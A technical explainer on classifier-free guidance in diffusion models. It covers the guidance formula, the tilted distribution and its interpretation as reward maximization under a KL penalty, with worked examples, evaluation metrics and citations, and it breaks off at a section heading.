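# Classifier-free guidance and contrastive decoding: sampling past the learned distribution

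## How generators learn a distribution and how they are sampled

Classifier-free guidance and contrastive decoding are two ways to sample from a trained generative model without changing its weights. At each step of generation, the sampler computes two predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) presented classifier-free guidance for image models, where the same network runs once with the class label and once without it. Contrastive decoding, used for language models, takes its two predictions from a strong model and a weak one. The guidance weight, γ, sets how much the difference is exaggerated, and γ = 1 means no exaggeration. Moderate values of γ tend to give sharper pictures and better prose, but large values give garish pictures or outputs that all look alike.

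Generative models learn to imitate a body of data. Researchers disagree about whether a guided model still imitates that data or instead optimizes some quantity it has learned, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the unguided model does.

A generative model is a neural network that represents a probability distribution over images, texts or sounds and can generate new examples from it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training as adjusting the network until its distribution comes close to the unknown one that produced a finite set of examples. A conditional generator represents a distribution p(x|c) over outputs x for each condition c, which may be a class label, a caption or the opening of a text. This requires only a small change to the network, which in Ho and Salimans's image models receives c as an additional input.

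### Why matching the data minimizes the loss

The most common training loss is log-loss, the average of −log p(x|c) over the training examples. Suppose that 10% of the pictures captioned "dog" in a training set show a puppy and the rest show an adult dog, and that a model gives puppies the probability q. Its average log-loss on this distinction is −0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q). This is 0.693 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) at q = 0.5, 0.470 at q = 0.01, and 0.325 at q = 0.1, which is the minimum. The model therefore does best by matching the frequency in the data. A guesser that aimed only to be right as often as possible would answer "adult" every time, but its log-loss would be infinite because it would give the puppies in the data probability zero.

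The general form of the argument uses the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures in nats how far one distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. When p is the data distribution and q is the model, the first term depends only on the data, so lowering the log-loss is the same as lowering the divergence, as Lai and colleagues show. The model with q = 0.01 has a divergence of about 0.14 nats from the dog data. For comparison, Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, derive the divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance as the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which is half a nat when the means are one standard deviation apart.

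The order of the arguments matters. A model that never draws a puppy is infinitely far from the data in the direction above, but only 0.105 nats away in the other direction, KL(model‖data). Training uses the first direction, so it pushes the model to cover everything in the data. A procedure that used the second could leave out puppies with only a small penalty.

A generator that learns the distribution exactly is calibrated, meaning that under a given condition it produces each kind of output as often as it occurs in the data. If 10% of the training pictures captioned "dog" show a puppy, so do 10% of its samples for "dog". Checking this requires drawing many samples and counting. Calibration doesn't guarantee quality, because if one training photograph in twenty is out of focus, a calibrated generator makes one blurred picture in twenty. Exact calibration is reached only at the minimum of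 the loss, and a real network, with limited capacity and data, only gets close to it.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM), showed that this could produce high-quality pictures. They began with the reverse operation. Take a clean image $x_0$ and, over 1,000 steps, shrink it slightly and add a little Gaussian noise each time, until only noise remains. Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so one can jump to any step t directly:

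$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Training consists of drawing an image, a step and some noise, forming $x_t$, and adjusting the network so that its estimate of ε from $x_t$ has a smaller squared error.

The score connects that recipe to probability. The score of a distribution is $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the sample. It is like an arrow at every possible image, with one component per pixel value, pointing where log-density rises fastest. According to *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), Hyvärinen introduced fitting a model by matching these arrows, which avoids computing the constant that makes a density sum to one, and Vincent later connected the idea to denoising. The average squared gap between two score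 fields is zero only if the two distributions coincide. The noise estimate with the least squared error is the score of the noisy data, multiplied by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. A network that denoises perfectly has therefore learned the data distribution at every level of noise.

The network learns how common each kind of image is because its best estimate is an average. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the estimate with the least squared error is their mean, with each weighted by its probability given the noisy image. In a one-dimensional version of the dog example, adults are at +1 and puppies at −1, there are nine adults to every puppy, and noise of standard deviation 0.5 is added without rescaling the points. A noisy point at 0 is equally far from both, yet the best estimate of its clean value is 0.8, because nine in ten of the points that land there started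 as adults. The estimate is zero only when the noisy point is at about −0.27. A network trained on squared error has to learn this tilt toward adults, and so it stores the nine-to-one ratio.

To draw a sample, DDPM runs the noising backwards:

1. Draw $x_T$ as pure Gaussian noise.
2. Run the network on the current $x_t$ (with the condition c, if there is one) to get a noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$, which is the score up to a factor.
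3. Remove a small part of the estimated noise and rescale: $\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta\right)$, where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step t of the forward process and $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$.
4. Add a small amount of fresh noise, except at the very last step, and go back to 2.

Guidance intervenes in step 2, where it puts an exaggerated mixture of two noise estimates in the place of one.

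Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (DDIM), kept the trained network and dropped the fresh noise. Their sampler first computes the clean image that the noise estimate implies, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. It then re-noises this image to the next lower level with the same estimate:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta .$$

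In the deterministic version of a DDPM, the starting noise determines the final picture. This version was designed to make sampling faster. Drawing 50,000 tiny images from a DDPM took about 20 hours on one graphics card, while the deterministic version can skip most of the noise levels and produces good pictures 10 to 50 times faster.

In the ideal case, the two samplers draw from the same distribution. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, took the limit of infinitely many small steps and showed that every such random process has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution at each noise level. In the one-dimensional example, the random sampler can send the same starting noise to either point, while the deterministic one sends the lowest tenth of starting values to −1 and the rest to +1, but a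 tenth of the samples are puppies with either sampler. The samplers share the same distribution at each moment but not necessarily the paths that individual samples take, a distinction that *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) makes explicitly.

The agreement also requires an exact score and an exact solution of the equations. Real samplers have neither, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the resulting errors affect random and deterministic samplers differently. Song and colleagues ran both kinds for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and measured the distance from real images by FID, where lower is better. With one way of adding noise, the random sampler scored 4.79 and the deterministic one 15.41. With another, they scored 3.21 and 3.59. So even at γ = 1, the output depends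 somewhat on the sampler.

### Next-token sampling and temperature

Language models use a simpler procedure. They split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute its probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The log-loss of the text is therefore the sum of the log-losses of its tokens, so the argument about puppies applies at every position. To generate text, a sampler computes the distribution over the next token, draws a token from it, appends that token and repeats. This samples the model's distribution exactly, without the step-size errors of diffusion.

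Most users adjust that distribution, usually with a temperature τ, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches one. If the next word is "adult" with probability 0.9 and "puppy" with probability 0.1, then τ = 0.5 squares both numbers, and after rescaling "puppy" falls from 10% to 1.2%. Users who lower the temperature deliberately give up calibration in the hope that common continuations are better.

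Applying this token by token can give a different distribution from applying it to whole texts. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or B, with probability 0.4, followed by only one possible ending. Squaring the probabilities of complete texts gives B 82%, because its single text is far more probable than any text that begins with A. Squaring at each token instead gives A 69%. Guidance raises the same difficulty, because a rule applied at each step need not produce the distribution that the same rule would define for finished outputs.

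Low-temperature sampling is especially difficult in diffusion models. The obvious analogues are to scale up the score or add less noise during sampling, but Ho and Salimans, citing earlier work by Dhariwal and Nichol, report that both produce blurry, low-quality images. Scaling the score at a given noise level sharpens the distribution of noisy images, which is different from sharpening the distribution of clean images and then adding noise. Guidance came into use partly as a substitute for low temperature, since it produces better individual images with less variety.

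### Two meanings of "score"

In the diffusion literature, a score is the gradient defined above, which is a vector. In most other contexts, including other areas of machine learning, a score is a single number that people want to be high, such as a test result or a model's rating of an answer. The phrase "guidance follows a learned score" describes the use of the gradient, but it could be misread as a claim that guidance optimizes such a number. From here on, "score" means only the gradient, and "reward" means any number that a procedure raises, whether or not a person chose it as a goal.

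Score-based samplers draw from the distribution instead of seeking its peaks, even though the score points towards higher log-density. In Langevin dynamics, the oldest such sampler, each update moves x by a small multiple ε of the score and then adds Gaussian noise of variance 2ε. Without the noise, x climbs to the nearest peak and stays there. With the noise, small enough steps and a long enough run, x visits each region in proportion to its probability. In high dimensions, typical samples can be far from the peak. For standard Gaussian noise over the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image, the densest point is all zeros, a uniform grey square, but random draws lie about 55 from that point and almost never come close. DDIM adds no noise and still does not climb to the peaks. In the continuous-time limit, its score term is half the size of the random sampler's, which is the size needed to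 move the samples from one noise level's distribution to the next without concentrating them at the peaks.

The true score is by definition the gradient of the log density, but Ho and Salimans note that an unconstrained network can output a vector field that is not the gradient of any scalar function. This further complicates reading a reward off a diffusion model, because one has to show that a learned quantity exists before claiming that a sampler maximizes it.

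### How researchers measure the outputs

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between a generator and the world's photographs, so experiments rely on stand-ins. The most common for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, records the activations of one of its late layers, fits a Gaussian to each set and computes

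$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with means μ and covariances Σ for the real (r) and generated (g) images. Lower is better. Poor pictures raise it and so does missing variety, and the number alone does not tell which of the two happened. It also depends on the reference set: Ho and colleagues got 3.17 for their CIFAR-10 model against the training images and 5.24 against the test images.

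A model's FID can improve while its log-loss gets worse. The exact likelihood bound for a diffusion model weights the noise levels unequally, and Ho and colleagues tried removing the weights. The bound got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension, while FID improved from 13.51 to 3.17. As Song and colleagues observe in the DDIM paper, a network free to fit each noise level separately has the same optimum under any weights. Removing the weights therefore leaves the target unchanged but affects where a finite network makes its mistakes. Researchers were already accepting somewhat worse likelihood for better-looking pictures before classifier-free guidance.

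The Inception Score, for which higher is better, uses the same classifier but no real images. For each generated picture x, the classifier gives a distribution over labels, p(y|x). The score is the exponential of the average KL divergence between that distribution and the average p(y) over all generated pictures. It is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the labels are spread widely, and it cannot exceed the number of classes. A generator that only ever produced one flawless picture per class could reach that maximum. Ho and Salimans say that the score favours easily classified images by design, so a higher Inception Score under guidance is weak evidence that the pictures are better in any other respect.

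Precision and recall separately measure two things that FID combines into one score. Precision is the share of generated images that fall close to some real image in the classifier's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall close to some generated one. If a generator stops producing puppies, its recall falls but its precision does not. Recall is poor at detecting that a kind of image has only become rarer. A generator that produces puppies 1% of the time instead of 10% may keep both its precision and its recall, because a handful of generated puppies is enough to cover the real ones.

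The nearest equivalent for text is MAUVE. It uses a language model to turn human and machine-written passages into vectors, groups the vectors into clusters, and compares how often each source falls into each cluster. It measures the KL divergence from each source to mixtures of the two, which keeps the divergences finite. Because it measures in both directions, the score falls both when the machine writes text unlike anything people write and when it never produces some kinds of human text. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. The score can fall when a kind of text becomes rare, not only when it disappears, but changes within a cluster don't affect it.

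## The guidance formula and the reward it implies

The first guidance method for diffusion models used a second network, an ordinary image classifier. Classifier-free guidance keeps the same formula but drops the classifier, so it is easier to start with the older method.

### Classifier guidance

Suppose a generator has learned p(x), the distribution of all its training images, and a user wants only dogs. The user needs p(x|c) with c = "dog", and Bayes' rule gives it as p(x) p(c|x) / p(c). A classifier estimates the factor p(c|x), the probability that image x carries the label c. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to x removes p(c), which doesn't depend on x:

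$$\nabla_x \log p(x|c) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c|x).$$

The score for dogs is therefore the score for all images plus the direction in which the classifier's log-probability for "dog" rises fastest.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, built a sampler on this identity for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the classifier on noisy images, because the sampler consults it at every noise level. One step of their sampler runs as follows:

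1. Run the diffusion model on the current image to get the mean μ and covariance Σ of the Gaussian that the next, slightly cleaner image will come from.
2. Compute the gradient g of log p(c|x) with the classifier.
3. Draw the next image from a Gaussian with covariance Σ and mean μ + sΣg, where s is an adjustable scale.

The shift in step 3 is an approximation. The exact conditional step would multiply the Gaussian by p(c|x), and the product generally has no simple form. But when the steps are small, the Gaussian is narrow and log p(c|x) is almost linear across it. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function with gradient g shifts its mean by Σg and leaves its covariance unchanged. For DDIM, which adds no noise, Dhariwal and Nichol instead subtract $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the gradient from the noise estimate.

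By Bayes' rule, s = 1 would sample p(x|c) given an exact model, an exact classifier and small enough steps. In Dhariwal and Nichol's first experiments with an unconditional model, the classifier gave samples generated at s = 1 a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the pictures did not look like that class. This points to errors in the networks or the approximation. Scaling up the gradient fixed the problem and raised the classifier's probability to nearly 100%. Their example corgis are unconvincing at s = 1 and recognizable at s = 10. The larger scale also changed the target distribution.

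The new target follows from $s\,\nabla_x \log p(c|x) = \nabla_x \log p(c|x)^s$, which means that scaling the gradient by s replaces the classifier's probability by its s-th power. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that this is exactly equivalent to lowering the classifier's temperature only if one rescales the powers to sum to one over the labels. Suppose that two images each have a 40% probability of being a dog. For the first, the rest is split evenly between "wolf" and "fox", and for the second, all of it goes to "wolf". Guidance uses the plain power, so with s = 2 both images get 0.16. A classifier at half the temperature would give the first 47% and the second 31%.

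The sampler uses the slope of the classifier's log-probability, which can be badly wrong even when the classifier is accurate. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) demonstrates this with classifiers whose KL divergence from the true label probabilities shrinks towards zero while the error in the guidance term remains substantial. For example, if the log-probability is off by a sine wave of height 0.01 that repeats every 0.01 units, its value is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is wrong by as much as 6.3.

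Zhao and Schwing (2026), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, doubt the decomposition itself. Its derivation assumes that the noising process is the same with or without the image's label. On one-dimensional data with two clusters, they trained a conditional diffusion model and, separately, an unconditional model with a classifier. Samples from the two took different paths even when they started from the same noise. However, the noise that a DDPM adds does not depend on the label, so the assumption holds by construction, and errors in the trained networks are a likelier cause of the difference. In a more informative comparison, they kept the diffusion model and starting noise fixed and replaced a linear classifier with a nonlinear one, which produced entirely different paths.

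### Dropping the label

Ho and Salimans wanted to do without the classifier, partly because it complicates training. It has to work on noisy images, so one generally can't plug in an existing classifier. Their alternative uses Bayes' rule in the other direction. Since p(c|x) = p(c) p(x|c) / p(x), anyone who knows both the conditional and the unconditional density already has a classifier, which they call the implicit classifier. The gradient of its logarithm is the difference between two scores:

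$$\nabla_x \log p(c|x) = \nabla_x \log p(x|c) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

A single network can learn both scores. During training, each image's label is replaced, with some fixed probability, by a special "no label" input. The network learns the conditional score from the images that keep their labels and the unconditional score from the others. This is otherwise ordinary diffusion training. Ho and Salimans tried dropping 10%, 20% and 50% of the labels. Dropping 10% or 20% worked about equally well, and dropping 50% was consistently worse, so they concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity.

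To draw a sample, one runs the network twice at each step on the same noisy image, once with the label and once without, and combines the two noise estimates:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) + (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing),$$

where ∅ stands for the missing label. The combined estimate then goes into the usual DDPM or DDIM update. If the network estimates the noise in one pixel at 0.5 with the label and 0.3 without it, the result is 0.3 at γ = 0, 0.5 at γ = 1 and 0.9 at γ = 3. Between 0 and 1 the formula averages the two estimates. Above 1 it goes past the conditional estimate to a value that neither run of the network produced.

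The second run roughly doubles the computation in each step. Ho and Salimans also mention a way to avoid training on missing labels. The unconditional density is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how common each class is, so one could compute its score from the conditional outputs. This would take one run per class at every step, which is practical only when there are few classes.

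The meaning of the "unconditional" run depends on which inputs the developers dropped in training. In *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching*, Floros, Koritska and colleagues (2026) studied models that edit a source picture according to a written instruction. These models apply guidance only to the text, so both runs receive the source picture. All the training examples were edits, so the run without an instruction learned to predict the average edit rather than leave the picture unchanged. When the researchers sampled from it alone, it returned distorted versions of the source. In such a model, guidance pushes away from an average edit, which may not be what a user who raises γ intends.

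### Conventions for the weight

A guidance scale of 3 can mean γ = 3 or γ = 4, depending on the paper. Ho and Salimans write the combination as (1 + w) times the conditional estimate minus w times the unconditional one, so w = γ − 1, and plain conditional sampling is w = 0. *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment* (2024) also assigns plain conditional sampling a scale of 0. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) starts from the unconditional output and adds λ times the difference, so λ = γ.

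Classifier guidance can be applied to an unconditional model or to one that already receives the label. Ho and Salimans show that guiding the unconditional model with a scale of w + 1 is in theory equivalent to guiding the conditional model with a scale of w, but Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results with a conditional model.

| Source | What the weight multiplies | Plain conditional sampling | Conversion |
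|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Salimans | the difference, added to the conditional estimate | w = 0 | γ = w + 1 |
| *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment* | the log-ratio of the densities, added to the conditional log-density | s = 0 | γ = s + 1 |
| *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* | the difference, added to the unconditional output | λ = 1 | γ = λ |
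| Dhariwal and Nichol, unconditional model | the classifier's gradient | s = 1 | γ = s |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, conditional model | the classifier's gradient | s = 0 | γ = s + 1 |

### The tilted distribution

Noise estimates are scores up to a factor, so the guided estimate corresponds to the combined score γ∇log p(x|c) + (1 − γ)∇log p(x). Multiplying a logarithm by a number is the same as raising its argument to a power, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying. The combination is therefore the score of

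$$p_\gamma(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x|c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma},$$

where Z makes the total equal to one and disappears when one takes the gradient. This is the tilted distribution. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes it as p(x|c) multiplied by (p(x|c)/p(x))^(γ−1), which makes it easy to see that γ = 1 removes the tilt.

Substituting p(x|c) = p(x) p(c|x) / p(c) gives a third form. The powers of p(x) combine to γ + (1 − γ) = 1, and p(c)^γ is a constant, so

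$$p_\gamma(x|c) \propto p(x)\,p(c|x)^{\gamma}.$$

The weight thus acts only on the classifier term. An image gains probability if its label is easy to infer, regardless of how common the image is.

Because p(c|x) is a probability, it can't exceed one, so the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) can't exceed 1/p(c). With exact densities, this bound keeps Z finite for every γ above 1, and any image with zero probability under p(x|c) also has zero probability under the tilted distribution.

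The guidance formula suggests a target distribution, but Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither DDPM nor DDIM with guidance samples from it in general.

### Reward maximization with a KL penalty

The same distribution is also the solution to an optimization problem. Take a base distribution p₀, a reward r(x) and a positive number β, and look for the distribution q that maximizes

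$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second subtracts β for every nat by which q diverges from the base. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune chatbots, uses this objective, with r as a network's prediction of which answers people will prefer and p₀ as the model before fine-tuning. The penalty takes the new distribution as its first argument, so dropping a rare kind of output, such as the puppies in the earlier example, adds little to it.

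The solution requires no calculus. Define q\* as the base multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by the constant Z that makes it sum to one. Then log q\*(x) = log p₀(x) + r(x)/β − log Z, and putting this into the objective gives

$$J(q) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log q(x) - \log p_0(x) - \frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at q = q\*, so q\* is the only maximizer:

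$$q^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this short proof. Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives the result from a more general identity and traces its history. Physicists know q\* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Todorov and Kappen independently found related results in control theory in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered them.

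The result applies to guidance when the base is p(x|c), the reward r is log p(c|x), and 1/β is γ − 1. Then exp(r/β) = p(c|x)^(γ−1), so the solution is the tilted distribution, which is proportional to p(x|c) p(c|x)^(γ−1). A weight of γ = 3 corresponds to β = 0.5, so the objective subtracts half a nat of reward for each nat of divergence from p(x|c). As γ falls towards 1, β grows without limit, and the increasing penalty brings the solution back to p(x|c).

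The base could equally be p(x), with the same reward, and then 1/β = γ. Plain conditional sampling is then also reward maximization, with β = 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use this equivalence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treating the base as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so with β = 1 the optimum is the model's own distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

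In Bayesian terms, guidance counts the same evidence several times. At γ = 3, the sampler's target is proportional to p(x) p(c|x)³. This would be the correct posterior if three annotators, who each independently give image x the label c with probability p(c|x), had all chosen c, but the user gave only one label.

### An example with three outcomes

Let the condition c be the caption "beach", and suppose there are only three kinds of beach picture. A shows people outdoors, B shows open water and C shows a sandcastle. Their probabilities are as follows:

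| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beach pictures | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of all pictures | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 2 | 10 |

The remaining 0.34 of all pictures are of kinds that never have the caption "beach", and the tilted distribution gives them zero probability at every γ above zero. Multiplying the ratios by p(c), the share of all pictures with the caption, turns them into classifier probabilities. If p(c) is 0.1, the implicit classifier gives 12% for A, 20% for B and 100% for C. People outdoors are the most common sight in beach pictures but are also common in other pictures, whereas pictures of sandcastles are rare but all have the caption.

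At γ = 3, each share of beach pictures is multiplied by the square of its ratio:

- A: 0.6 × 1.2² = 0.864
- B: 0.3 × 2² = 1.2
- C: 0.1 × 10² = 10

Dividing by the total, 12.064, gives about 0.07, 0.10 and 0.83. A sampler that reached this distribution would draw a sandcastle in five out of six beach pictures, although only one in ten real beach pictures shows one. The distribution's KL divergence from p(x|c) would be about 1.49 nats.

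Lowering the temperature does the opposite. Raising p(x|c) to the power 3 gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, or about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004 after rescaling, so sandcastles nearly vanish. Low temperature also solves a reward problem of the same form, with the same base and β, but its reward is log p(x|c), so it favours the most common outcome, while guidance favours the most distinctive one. In many datasets these will overlap, since a typical picture of a class is often easy to recognize, but the example separates them to show the difference.

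| | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from p(x\|c), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.75 | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −1.07 | 0.39 |
| γ = 3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.83 | −0.31 | 1.49 |
| γ = 5 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.994 | −0.01 | 2.26 |
| Low temperature, power 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.004 | −2.06 | 0.22 |

The mean reward is the average of log p(c|x), with p(c) = 0.1. Guidance raises it close to its maximum of zero, while low temperature lowers it below its value under plain sampling. At each γ, the tilted distribution has the highest mean reward of any distribution with the same or lower KL divergence from p(x|c), because a better one would have a higher J. In this example, any distribution with a mean reward above −0.31 must have a KL divergence of more than 1.49 nats.

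Each unit of γ multiplies the odds of C against A by 10/1.2, or about 8.3, so as γ grows, the distribution approaches one that produces only sandcastles. The KL divergence rises towards −ln 0.1, about 2.30 nats, but never reaches it. In general, the distribution approaches p(x|c) restricted to the outcomes with the highest p(c|x), and the divergence stays below minus the log of their combined probability under p(x|c).

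This ceiling exists because the top outcome has a nonzero share of the data. For images, which vary continuously, the divergence can grow without limit. In one of Bradley and Nakkiran's examples, p(x) is a Gaussian with variance 2 and p(x|c) is a Gaussian with variance 1, both centred at zero. The tilted distribution is then a Gaussian with variance 2/(γ + 1), which narrows as γ rises. Its divergence from p(x|c) is 0.10 nats at γ = 3 and 1.47 nats at γ = 99, and for large γ it grows roughly as half the logarithm of γ.

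### How much the reward interpretation explains

*Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) states the connection in a section title, "Classifier-free Guidance is Secretly Doing RLHF." The paper is about distillation, which here means training a new generator to produce in one step what a diffusion model produces in many. Luo proves that when the diffusion model uses guidance, the training gradient is the same as for maximizing a reward under a KL penalty, with the reward and the penalty each summed over all noise levels. The reward is the log-ratio of the conditional to the unconditional density, and the guidance weight equals 1 + 1/β, which agrees with 1/β = γ − 1.

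The theorem is about training a one-step generator, though. Luo also describes guidance in general as RLHF at inference time, which goes beyond the theorem because an ordinary guided sampler takes no gradient steps on this objective. The rewards also have different sources. In RLHF, a network learns preferences from people's comparisons of outputs, whereas the reward in guidance comes from the association between images and captions in the training data and requires no preference judgments. For the prompt "beach", for example, an image of a sandcastle gets a high reward because sandcastles predict that word.

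Any distribution q that is positive wherever the base p₀ is positive is optimal for the reward β log(q/p₀). *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) applies this fact to reinforcement learning for image models, where penalizing divergence from the guided model's outputs instead of the plain model's amounts to adding a reward proportional to the log-ratio of the two output distributions. This identity holds for whatever distribution the guided sampler produces, whether or not that distribution is tilted.

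The claim about guidance is therefore interesting only because of the particular reward. This reward measures how strongly an image implies its label, which can be defined without mentioning the guided distribution. The reward also stays the same at every γ, which changes only the reward's weight relative to the divergence penalty. A reward constructed afterwards from q would generally have neither property.

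A high value of this reward also differs from a high value of what the label describes, which matters when the condition is a number. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, show that when a generator of actions is conditioned on an estimate of how good the action is, guidance favours actions that match the requested value and penalizes better and worse ones equally. Suppose an image's recorded rating varies around its true rating with a standard deviation of 1, and a user asks for an 8. Up to a constant, the reward log p(c|x) is then −(8 − a)²/2 for an image whose true rating is a. It is 0 for an 8 and −2 for both a 6 and a 10. At γ = 3, the tilt multiplies the unconditional probability of an image rated 10 by e⁻⁶, or 0.0025, relative to one rated 8.

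Zhou and Levine change the reference model so that guidance maximizes a value instead of matching it. They subtract the conditional score for a low value from the conditional score for a high value, and add a multiple of the difference to the unconditional score. With the labels 9 and 7 in the rating example, the squares cancel and the difference in log-probability is 2a − 16, which rises steadily with the true rating. Guidance with such pairs can therefore be used to improve a policy.

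### When there is no implicit classifier

Everything so far assumes exact densities. A real sampler has two outputs of a neural network, and Ho and Salimans stress that neither the outputs nor their difference need be the gradient of any function, including a classifier's log-probability. In a gradient field, the slope added up around any closed loop must be zero, because the loop returns to the same height. The field that assigns the arrow (−y, x) to each point (x, y) of a plane fails this test. Its arrows run in circles, so following them once around the unit circle gives a total climb of 2π despite ending at the starting point, which is impossible for any height function. Where the difference between the two outputs contains such swirls, there is strictly speaking no reward log p(c|x) for the sampler to follow.

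The implied classifier can fail in another way, even when both outputs are gradients. Suppose the network's conditional and unconditional densities are Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 1 and 0 respectively. The ratio p(x|c)/p(x) then grows without limit as x increases. For true densities this ratio can't exceed 1/p(c), but two learned estimates need not obey this bound. The tilted distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1 centred at γ. At γ = 5 its centre is four standard deviations from the centre of p(x|c), and it keeps moving away as γ increases because the reward has no ceiling.

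One also cannot recover the reward from the guided output at a single weight. *When Anchors Shift the Target* notes that changes in the conditional and unconditional predictions can cancel. At γ = 3, for example, adding h to the conditional prediction and 1.5h to the unconditional one leaves the guided prediction unchanged, since 3h − 2 × 1.5h = 0. But the implied reward is derived from the difference between the two predictions, which has changed by 0.5h.

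Ho and Salimans also could not be sure that the implicit classifier would be good. They cite earlier findings that classifiers built by inverting a generative model usually do worse than classifiers trained directly, and that the theoretical guarantees no longer hold when the generative model is wrong. They therefore justified the method empirically, by showing that it produced the same trade-off between FID and Inception Score as classifier guidance.

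Classifier guidance might have improved FID and the Inception Score by fooling classifiers. An adversarial attack changes an image along a classifier's gradient until the classifier assigns it the wanted label, often without making the image look any more like that label to a person. Classifier guidance also moves images along a classifier's gradient, and both metrics depend on a classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that they could raise the gradient scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. But the concern was reasonable, because at s = 1 the classifier assigned their samples a probability of about 50% for the intended classes, while people did not recognize those classes in the images. Ho and Salimans answered that their formula contains no classifier gradient and that its steps are in general not the gradient of any classifier. They concluded that their method can't be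 interpreted as a gradient-based attack on a classifier, and that a pure generative model can improve these metrics without such an attack.

The argument refutes the suspicion that guidance exploits the gradients of an image classifier, since the sampler never uses any. It is weaker as an argument that guidance follows no classifier at all. The better the network learns the two scores, the closer their difference comes to the gradient of log p(c|x), so a perfect model would exactly follow the gradient of its own implicit classifier. An imperfect model follows that gradient plus an error, but it can still raise log p(c|x) without following the exact gradient. Whether the sampler does so in practice has to be measured.

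## What guided diffusion samplers actually produce

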